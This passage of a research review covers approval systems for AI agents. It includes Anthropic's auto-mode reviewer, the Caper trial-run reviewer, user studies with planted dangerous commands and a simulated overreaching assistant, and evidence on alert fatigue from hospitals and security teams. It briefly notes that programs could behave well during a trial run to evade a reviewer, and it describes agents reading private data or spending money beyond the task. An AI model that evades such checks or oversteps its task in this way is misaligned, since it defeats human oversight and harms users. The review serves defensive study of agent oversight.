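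Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, partly because it had blocked far more planted dangerous commands than human testers had. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The reviewer's weaknesses therefore affect many people who did not choose to use it.

One of those weak points is harm that does not appear in the text of a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears old build files. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one project and erase the source code in another. They built 102 tasks with hidden harm, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% for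 an agent with no approval system. Auto mode blocked the command in 4% of the safe tasks. The researchers used a different agent and reviewer model from Anthropic's, so these rates may not match those of Anthropic's version.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it changes, and gives a short report to a reviewing model. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 63% to 7%. The share of safe tasks wrongly blocked also fell, from 4% to 2%.

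A further comparison, in the researchers' own setup, shows why this worked. A reviewer that predicted a command's effects from the files it used allowed harm in 4% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 62% of the safe ones. With a record of the actual effects, it allowed harm in 8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the safe ones. The record greatly reduced false positives with little increase in harm, whereas a stricter threshold would only have traded one type of error for the other.

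Caper cannot undo effects that leave the isolated copy, so it has to cut off outside network access during the trial run. It also covers only shell commands, and *Shall We Approve?* did not test it against attackers who know about the trial run and write programs that behave well until it is over. For an office assistant, a similar trial run could show that tidying a folder would delete four hundred files, including some that belong to colleagues. It would help much less with messages, because the recipient and attachment are already visible before sending, and the difficult question is whether the user meant to send that file to that person.

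## Controlled experiments on how people answer approval prompts

Three studies from 2026 showed people approval prompts from AI agents and deliberately included some harmful requests. They draw on nearly two decades of experiments on security warnings, in which researchers developed the idea that people tune out repeated prompts.

### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic showed planted commands to 1,053 testers from a research vendor as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

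The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
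| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On these figures, having a person check whatever the reviewer let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands probably also looked the most harmless to people.

Anthropic made the product that performed better in this comparison, but the vendor recorded the answers, and the gap is far too wide to be explained by small choices in the analysis. The setting is a bigger concern. Testers lose nothing by approving a dangerous command in someone else's test environment, and may reasonably assume that the environment is safe to break. The reviewer judges a command's text the same way in any environment, so the setting put only the people at a disadvantage. Developers working on their own code might well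 refuse more often.

The comparison also covers only one kind of error, because Anthropic does not report how many ordinary commands the testers refused or the reviewer would have blocked in these sessions. The missing figure matters more for the reviewer, since 86% of testers approved the planted command and so few can have been refusing everything. The reviewer's false positive rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's staff sessions but 32% on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. The 89% figure also applies to commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous, which are easier to catch than commands that result from an agent misreading a request.

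Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through" each session, not whether the vendor chose the position at random. If the position was not random, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Careful readers answer fewer prompts in the same time, so the group that had passed 50 prompts could contain a disproportionate number of fast clickers. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in each group.

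Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. If the refusal rate had stayed at its early level, it would have been about 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

### Where the idea of habituation comes from

Researchers suspected early on that people ignore security warnings because they see so many, but they seldom measured this effect. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier experiments, all limited to a single session, and in seven the researchers only inferred habituation from what people did or said. In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later attributed this to daily exposure to warnings.

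Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, a group based largely at Brigham Young University, studied how people get used to warnings using functional MRI, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports that the response in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which kept changing their appearance.

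Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, tested whether a warning's content keeps people from habituating to it. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each and in random order. Another 20 screens appeared only once, to check that people were not simply tiring. Repetition changed the response in 15 brain areas. Activity fell steadily across the six showings in 13 of them and rose in the other two, which belong to a network associated with mind wandering. Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screens in a few areas, but the response to both faded at much the same rate.

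A weaker brain response may not mean a worse decision, because the brain also becomes more efficient at processing familiar images. Vance and colleagues therefore paired a scanning study with one that recorded what people did. In the scanner, 15 people viewed 260 images a day for five days, most of them warnings, while a camera tracked their eyes. The number of points their eyes rested on fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only part of the previous day's loss overnight.

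In the second study, a field experiment, refusals of risky apps fell from 87% to 64% over three weeks. The 102 participants, all students, installed three apps a day on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. The students had first passed a quiz on four permissions they must always refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They saw about five permission warnings a day, 37% of which contained one of the four.

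The overall figure combines results that differed widely between the two versions of the warning. Among students whose warning always looked the same, refusals fell from 87% to 55%. For the other students, the warning's appearance changed each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated, and refusals fell only to 76%. Each earlier warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled when a risky warning came after a break of at least a day.

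Overload and rarity cannot explain much of this decline, because there were only five warnings a day and more than a third of them were real. Some students may have stopped worrying after they installed a risky app and nothing bad happened, but that would not explain why changing the design slowed the decline. Habituation is therefore the better explanation for at least part of it.

### A partial replication

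The brain studies share many researchers. Independent evidence comes from experiments with pop-up windows that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran in 2013 and 2014. They asked online workers to dismiss as many pop-ups as possible by pressing "Yes". After 1, 3 or 20 pop-ups, the message changed and told people to press "No", which would let them finish early. The researchers counted how many did so the first time. Some participants saw an ordinary window. Others had to swipe the cursor across the message before the "Yes" button would work.

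*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated this test with the original software. The table shows the share of people who noticed the change.

| Earlier pop-ups | Ordinary window, original | Ordinary window, replication | Swipe, original | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The replication also found that people noticed the change less often with repetition and that making them swipe helped. However, fewer people noticed the change than in the original study, and swiping seemed to have lost its main attraction, which was its immunity to repetition. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers may have changed since then, partly because many have become experienced study participants.

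The top row matters most for interpreting Anthropic's result. After a single earlier pop-up, between half and three quarters of people shown an ordinary window missed an instruction that would have benefited them. They had been told to work fast and had no reason to expect anything important in the window. A low refusal rate early in a session is therefore not unusual in this kind of experiment.

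### Why so few testers refused from the start

Vance and colleagues' students began at 87%, while Anthropic's testers began at about 17%. The students knew which four permissions to look for and were using their own phones, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Anthropic's testers had no such list and nothing of their own to protect. Other experiments suggest roughly how much each difference matters.

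Busse and colleagues examined stakes in a second study, with 1,236 online workers. Participants were to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse any signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum if they accepted a bad message. Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. If stakes had the same effect on Anthropic's testers, the refusal rate would have been around 26% to 28%. That is a rough guess, and losing 50 cents matters far less than losing a production database. Still, it suggests that the lack of stakes lowered Anthropic's figure considerably but was not the only cause.

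Testers may also have been habituated before they arrived. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to harmless notifications carries over to a security warning that people have never seen. They paid 600 people to sort web images of Batman into photographs and drawings. After each image, a notification showed the person's score and required a click. Half saw a security warning after their first image, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth.

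People who had already clicked through 14 notifications paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect was larger when the warning resembled the notifications. To test whether fatigue explained the effect, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Fatigue should slow reactions to the duck as well as to the warning, and the comparison pointed to habituation instead. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, and reports that the carry-over from notifications to warnings shrinks when warnings look different or require a different kind of response.

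A coding agent's dangerous prompts look the same as its harmless ones, so a tester who had spent months approving such prompts at work could have started the session already clicking by habit. Even that tester's first responses in the session would not show how someone new to the prompts behaves. Anthropic does not report how much the testers had used coding agents before.

Another possibility is that testers read the command and did not see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that complex one-line commands can be hard to interpret. How likely this explanation is depends on the testers' skills. Anthropic's chart of the results labels them developers, which would make it less likely, but the article itself calls them professional testers.

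Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information in an approval prompt matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned 20 to each of four versions of the prompt, and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

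| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

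People who saw the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They did so even though twelve decisions are too few to cause fatigue and unsafe requests were as common as safe ones. Better prompts helped people distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Between the first version and the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points, while refusals of safe requests rose by only 6.

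Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them, which was the researchers' own idea, is less certain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The fuller prompts also took people at least twice as long as the short description, and participants rated them as more demanding. In ten minutes, a user could answer about 37 of the short prompts but only 18 of those that state the consequence.

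The study was partly about harm that people cannot see from an ordinary prompt, whereas Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so missing information probably explains less of Anthropic's result than of this one. But some of the unsafe requests were recognisable from the action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Even with the full facts, participants approved 10 of 40 of these requests when the facts came as a log and 7 of 40 when they came as a statement of the consequence. That is roughly what can be expected of people who are fresh, well informed and shown a high proportion of bad requests, and it is far better than the result for Anthropic's early testers, 83% of whom approved.

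### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones, so the tendency to miss rare targets should also have contributed. But people in Wolfe and colleagues' visual-search experiments still found 70% of the rare targets, so rarity of that kind alone could not have reduced refusals to 14%.

Rarity may have a stronger effect when the evidence is less clear. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, treats each prompt as producing some amount of evidence of danger. A person who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should refuse when the evidence is strong enough to satisfy

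*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed harm)

Here *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, and *L* is how many times more likely a harmful prompt is to produce that evidence than a harmless one. When harmful prompts are rare, *p* is small and the evidence must be strong.

People do not know *p*, the rate of harmful prompts, and have to estimate it from experience. If they start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then after *n* harmless prompts they should estimate the chance that the next one is harmful at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 7 after five prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. Suppose that the evidence from each kind of prompt follows a normal curve, that the two curves lie two standard deviations apart, and that approving a harmful prompt is as bad as refusing a harmless one. A reviewer with perfect attention who used these estimates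 would refuse 54% of harmful prompts after five harmless ones and only 17% after fifty.

Refusals could therefore fall over a session even without fatigue, because people learn that the prompts are nearly always harmless, which is close to the cry-wolf effect. Higher stakes or clearer danger would prevent this. By the same calculation, if a missed harm were 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the same reviewer would still refuse 84% of harmful prompts after fifty harmless ones. If both mistakes were equally bad but dangerous commands were easy to recognize, with the curves four standard deviations apart, the figure would be about 85%. So either most of Anthropic's testers could not easily tell that the command was dangerous, or they were not really reading, and in both cases the lack of stakes gave them less reason to refuse.

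In the app-store experiment, a new design and a period of rest both helped. Either should relieve habituation without changing what people have learned to expect, so the experiment is strong evidence of habituation. Anthropic did not test a new design or a period of rest.

In Busse and colleagues' second study, repetition and reason for suspicion varied together. Among people with an ordinary window, those who began with 20 harmless messages made 16 percentage points more wrong choices than those who began with one. But the researchers kept the frequency of bad messages roughly in line with the opening phase, so about half of the later messages were bad for people who began with one harmless message, compared with about one in twenty for those who began with 20. The people who began with one message saw less repetition and also had more reason to be suspicious, and either could explain the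 16-point difference.

### Fewer prompts without more care

Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), did not find that people answered approval prompts more carefully when there were fewer of them. That benefit would be expected if long runs of prompts make people careless, and this experiment is the closest thing to a test of it with an AI agent.

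The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, an automatic reviewer let eight of the necessary actions through and referred the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to 44 people. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

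The table combines figures that Yan reports with some that follow from them by division.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Average time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
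| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules cut prompts by about two fifths but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-reviewer design, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

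The "ask" option was the weak point. People chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most overreaching actions therefore triggered prompts, and people approved two thirds of these, which accounts for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without interfering with the user's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it for private data, while 23 chose "ask". They did not know in advance which actions would come up, so it was understandable that they wanted to judge each case.

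The 67% approval rate is not quite a fair comparison, because people who chose "never" saw no prompts about that kind of action, and those who did see them were probably more permissive to begin with. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because the last row of the table includes everyone. For example, if everyone who chose "never" counts as having refused, the assistant still read the private messages of 19 out of 35 people (54%), compared with 35% under per-action approval.

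The way Yan recruited people doesn't explain the gap between standing rules and per-action approval either. More than half of the standing-rules group joined after Yan stopped assigning people at random, but the gap was still 25 points among the randomly assigned participants. However, only 16 of those participants had standing rules.

People in the standing-rules group do not appear to have rushed, since they spent slightly longer on each prompt than people who had to answer all 18. Yan cannot say why they approved more. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that the system was working as they had asked. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so this feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

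Comparing the automatic reviewer's group with the per-action group gives a cleaner test of whether people take more care when they see fewer prompts, because both groups saw prompts about the same seven overreaching actions. The automatic reviewer's group saw eight fewer prompts about harmless actions, so a much larger share of its prompts deserved a refusal. It also spent about 50% longer on each prompt, partly because the easiest decisions had been removed. If people respond to how often an alarm is right, this group should have refused more of the overreaching actions, but it approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the per-action group. The difference is too small to show that fewer prompts did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

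Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In the per-action group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The sums of money were also small and imaginary. Approvals that contradicted participants' own earlier answers are better evidence of a problem. In the standing-rules group, people approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned a kind of overreach the same person had ruled out before the simulated day began.

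Yan's result is a good reason to doubt that cutting prompts automatically makes people more careful, but it is weak evidence about fatigue. Anthropic's lowest refusal rate appeared after 50 or more prompts. Yan's participants answered at most 18, over about two and a half minutes of decisions, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. People who are not yet tired of prompts have little to gain from seeing fewer. Brain responses can start to fade at the second exposure, so some habituation may have occurred even in such a short session. But the overreaching actions differed from one another and stayed within fixed parts of the day, so it is hard to separate a decline in attention from differences between the actions, such as a phone call in the morning and a lounge pass in the evening.

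An experiment on fatigue would need sessions several times as long, with rare harmful prompts at random positions. It would also have to vary the number of harmless prompts while keeping everything else the same, including what the prompts say and who decides which ones appear. None of the three 2026 studies did this.

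## Field evidence on alert fatigue in hospitals, security teams and control rooms

Electronic health records contain clinicians' responses to thousands of real alerts over several years, far more than anyone saw in the experiments with approval prompts. Ancker and colleagues used such records to compare overload and desensitisation as explanations of alert fatigue. They studied 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations or diabetes tests, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

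### Overload and desensitisation in primary care

The main measure was the share of alerts each clinician accepted. Accepting a reminder meant clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders it suggested. The researchers compared this share with the clinician's number of patients and visits per year, the number of alerts per visit, and how many illnesses the patients had. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the researchers treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

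The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. After adjustment, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits per year made a clear difference.

A fixed amount of time per visit could explain most of the 30% drop in acceptance. A doctor who has time to act on one reminder will accept 33% of them when there are three and 25% when there are four. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, so one more would lower acceptance by 24% if the doctor kept acting on the same number. That is within the study's confidence interval of 18% to 40%. An extra reminder may therefore take the place of another one without making doctors read any of them less carefully.

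The effect of repeats is harder to interpret because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to come back. Clinicians who dismiss most reminders would therefore see more repeats, even if the repeats had no effect on them. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its later appearances, compared with 52% for those who had first accepted it. But even if clinicians dismissed 88% of all repeats, their average acceptance would fall by only about 3% for each five-point rise in repeats. The rest of the 10% drop could come from overload or from differences between clinicians.

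The lack of a workload effect is weak evidence against time pressure, because yearly totals do not show how rushed a visit was. A part-time doctor with packed clinics would have a low total. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload would cause. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they took, explains this result.

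To test whether clinicians became desensitised, the researchers looked at reminders that were introduced during the study and stayed in use for at least six months. Desensitisation should have made acceptance peak early and then fall. Only one of the six reminders that met the criteria followed this pattern. It concerned flu vaccination for patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

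The results therefore supported overload more than desensitisation, but six reminders are too few to settle the question. Clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may also have stopped paying much attention to them before the new ones appeared. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

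### What override rates measure

The often-quoted range of 49% to 96% for overridden drug alerts comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) quotes that range but reports that clinicians overrode 37% of alerts, which is below it. In Ancker and colleagues' records, physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners 0.9%, so both groups overrode more than 99%. Because override rates vary so widely, they probably depend more on which alerts a system shows than on how tired its users are.

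Override rates also do not show whether anyone read the alert. In the survey *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Alerts were helpful according to 76%, and 81% felt overwhelmed by their number, so many must have held both views.

An override can also be the right decision. The doctor may know that a patient has taken the two drugs together for years, which the software may not take into account. Someone has to review the patients' notes to find out which overrides were mistakes. Ancker and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Miller and colleagues in which experts did this for warnings about drug interactions. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

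Miller and colleagues' result is better evidence of overload than a high override rate, because it concerns the mistakes themselves. Van der Sijs and colleagues' review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues found none either. These findings are compatible with Miller and colleagues' result if most alerts deserve to be overridden, because a few dangerous mistakes then barely change the override rate. Careless approval likewise barely changes the approval rate for an AI agent's prompts if most of them deserve approval.

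### Alerts about painkillers

Massmann and colleagues' study at Sanford Health, an American hospital and clinic system, shows how easily a justified override can be mistaken for alert fatigue. Some people have genetic variants that slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, which raises the risk of side effects. When a clinician prescribed one of these drugs to such a patient, the software displayed an alert and offered to remove the order. The researchers analysed 2,361 alerts about 978 patients between May 2020 and December 2024.

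Clinicians accepted 96% of alerts when the patient had no earlier prescription for these drugs. They accepted 71% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25% when it was more recent.

Doctors accepted alerts more often when more time had passed since the patient's last prescription, but this may not show that they recover from habituation after a rest. The researchers measured the gap for each patient, so the doctor could have seen the same alert for someone else that morning. A doctor renewing a prescription that the patient has recently taken without trouble also has a reason to continue that does not exist for a new prescription. The 409-day limit is uncertain, since the researchers chose it from the same data.

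The number of alerts per patient mattered little. Overridden alerts came from patients with slightly more alerts on average than accepted ones did (2.23 compared with 2.01), but the number no longer predicted overrides after adjustment for other factors. The strongest of these was earlier prescriptions, which multiplied the odds of an override by 39. Clinicians overrode 30% of alerts for patients who broke down the drugs most slowly, compared with 39% for those with a milder form of slow breakdown. This suggests that many clinicians were reading the alerts, although the difference was less certain after adjustment.

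Studies can also count an alert as accepted when it didn't change the clinician's decision. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the clinician ordered a different kind of painkiller, such as an opioid. Many of these orders came from standard bundles for pain relief, and the researchers think the patients would probably have received the opioid anyway.

### Bedside alarms

Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that researchers should study software alerts and bedside alarms separately, because they come from different sources and call for different responses. A doctor can dismiss a drug alert with a click, but a nurse responding to a bedside alarm may have to leave another patient.

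For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed the rooms of 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers watched the recordings and judged that only 13% of the intensive-care alarms and 1% of the ward alarms had needed action, including any such alarms that staff had missed or misinterpreted.

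About 76% of alarms in intensive care and 39% on the ward correctly described the patient's condition. The rest came from problems such as a sensor that moved. Even if perfect sensors eliminated these inaccurate alarms, only 17% of the alarms left in intensive care and under 3% of those on the ward would need action.

The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach the room, or look in through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped the response times by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the times in minutes. The modelled figures come from a statistical curve fitted to all the response times.

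| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median | Ward, time to answer three quarters of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

Nurses in intensive care responded more slowly as needless alarms increased. Results on the wards were less consistent. The median response time was slightly shorter after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30, but a quarter of alarms after 80 or more went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. If nurses had become less attentive to all alarms, the median response time should have risen too. The long waits could also mean that nurses were sometimes busy with other patients.

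Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also counted alarms from the same patient, so their results may reflect nurses learning that one child's alarms were unreliable rather than losing interest in alarms generally.

A larger study by the same group did not find the effect again. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. After adjustment for other factors, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The table shows some of the factors that did affect it.

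| Situation | Median response, minutes | Comparison | Median response, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially fatal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | Nurse caring for more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year of experience | 4.4 | More experienced nurse | 8.8 |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm had | 10.7 |
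| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The nurses seem to have judged which alarms were likely to matter. They responded faster when the alarm type was dangerous or the child had already needed help, and more slowly when a relative was there to notice a problem. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. But the study included at most 50 such alarms, so it could easily have missed an occasional dangerous delay.

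These results count against a short-term effect of needless alarms, and they carry more weight than those of the smaller study. They do not rule out an effect that builds up over years. Nurses who have spent years on a ward where 99% of alarms need no action may already respond slowly at the start of a shift, so another two hours of alarms would change little. New nurses responded faster, which fits this explanation, but they may have done so because they were less confident about which alarms could wait.

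Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study that found a similar pattern on a general children's unit, where nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because no action was needed.

In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) monitored ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit with private rooms. Each baby set off about 60 critical alarms per day. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was outside the room, someone entered within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

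Alarms in this intensive care unit were mostly so short that the problem had passed before anyone could have reached the baby. The median alarm lasted ten seconds for low blood oxygen and six seconds for a slow heartbeat, while nurses who responded within the 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds to arrive. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms. In a questionnaire, most said that critical alarms were clinically relevant, and they generally did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle. Response rates can therefore be low even when staff take alarms seriously.

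Reviews of many studies give a more negative picture. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and four a mixture. The problems included extra work, interruptions and loss of trust, and some wards switched alarms off to spare their nurses. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 articles and found reports of physical and psychological effects on nurses and risks to patients.

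The count of 30 out of 48 shows that complaints about alerts are common, but it doesn't measure how large the effects are. Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so a small pilot counts as much as a careful trial. They also group extra workload with missed alarms, although a nurse can find alarms exhausting and still answer the important ones. Of the 39 studies that looked at whether the same devices helped staff detect deteriorating patients earlier, 33 reported an improvement. A hospital that removed the monitors to avoid alarm fatigue would lose these earlier warnings.

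### What junior doctors say drives fatigue

Interviews can reveal reasons that click logs do not record. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten hospital sites in Australia, conducted between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone.

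Doctors often complained about the timing of alerts. Some alerts appeared as soon as a doctor opened a patient's chart to do something else. One doctor said that updating the patient's resuscitation plan was not a priority at that moment. A doctor may read such an alert properly and still dismiss it, intending to deal with it later, but the hospital's records will show only an override.

Doctors also dismissed alerts about decisions that were not theirs to make. A junior doctor who enters a drug order on a senior colleague's instructions has little freedom to change it. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume someone else would deal with it. Doctors paid more attention to alerts about medicines for patients going home, because they felt personally and legally responsible for mistakes.

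Several doctors described a process much like habituation. They read an alert carefully the first time, then learned to recognise it and stopped taking in the details. A mistake or a change of role could make them attentive again, but the habit came back. One said that changing an alert's colour or typeface would not help for long if it appeared 20 times a day. Vance and colleagues' experiment with varied warnings had more encouraging results, but those warnings changed every time and people saw only about five a day.

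New doctors also learned from watching colleagues complain about alerts and click through them. If a whole department behaves this way, a newcomer may dismiss alerts from the first week, before repeated exposure has had time to affect their behavior.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens, because the researchers recruited volunteers, partly through their own professional networks, and did not observe them at work. People may also be unable to report what they failed to notice. Still, the doctors' accounts suggest that a doctor can cope with many patients if each one brings few interruptions, which helps explain why Ancker and colleagues found a strong effect of reminders per visit but no effect of visits per year.

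### Security analysts

Security teams face far more alerts than a doctor or nurse does. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes an operations centre that receives 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Spending one minute on each would occupy 50 people working eight-hour shifts on the quietest day and about 280 on the busiest, and would uncover between two and 13 true attacks a day. No team can examine so many alerts individually, so software has to group or dismiss most of them before a person looks.

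Almost half of the alerts there had a legitimate business explanation. These resemble accurate bedside alarms that need no action. A more precise detector would still report them, because the activity really happened. An analyst needs to know why it happened, just as a nurse needs to know whether a fast heartbeat comes from illness or from crying.

These figures show that analysts are overloaded, but not how their attention changes over a shift or a career. There is little direct evidence on that, since few of the studies Ndichu and colleagues reviewed came from working operations. Attackers have nevertheless exploited alert fatigue in ordinary users by sending repeated login prompts until someone approves one.

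### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

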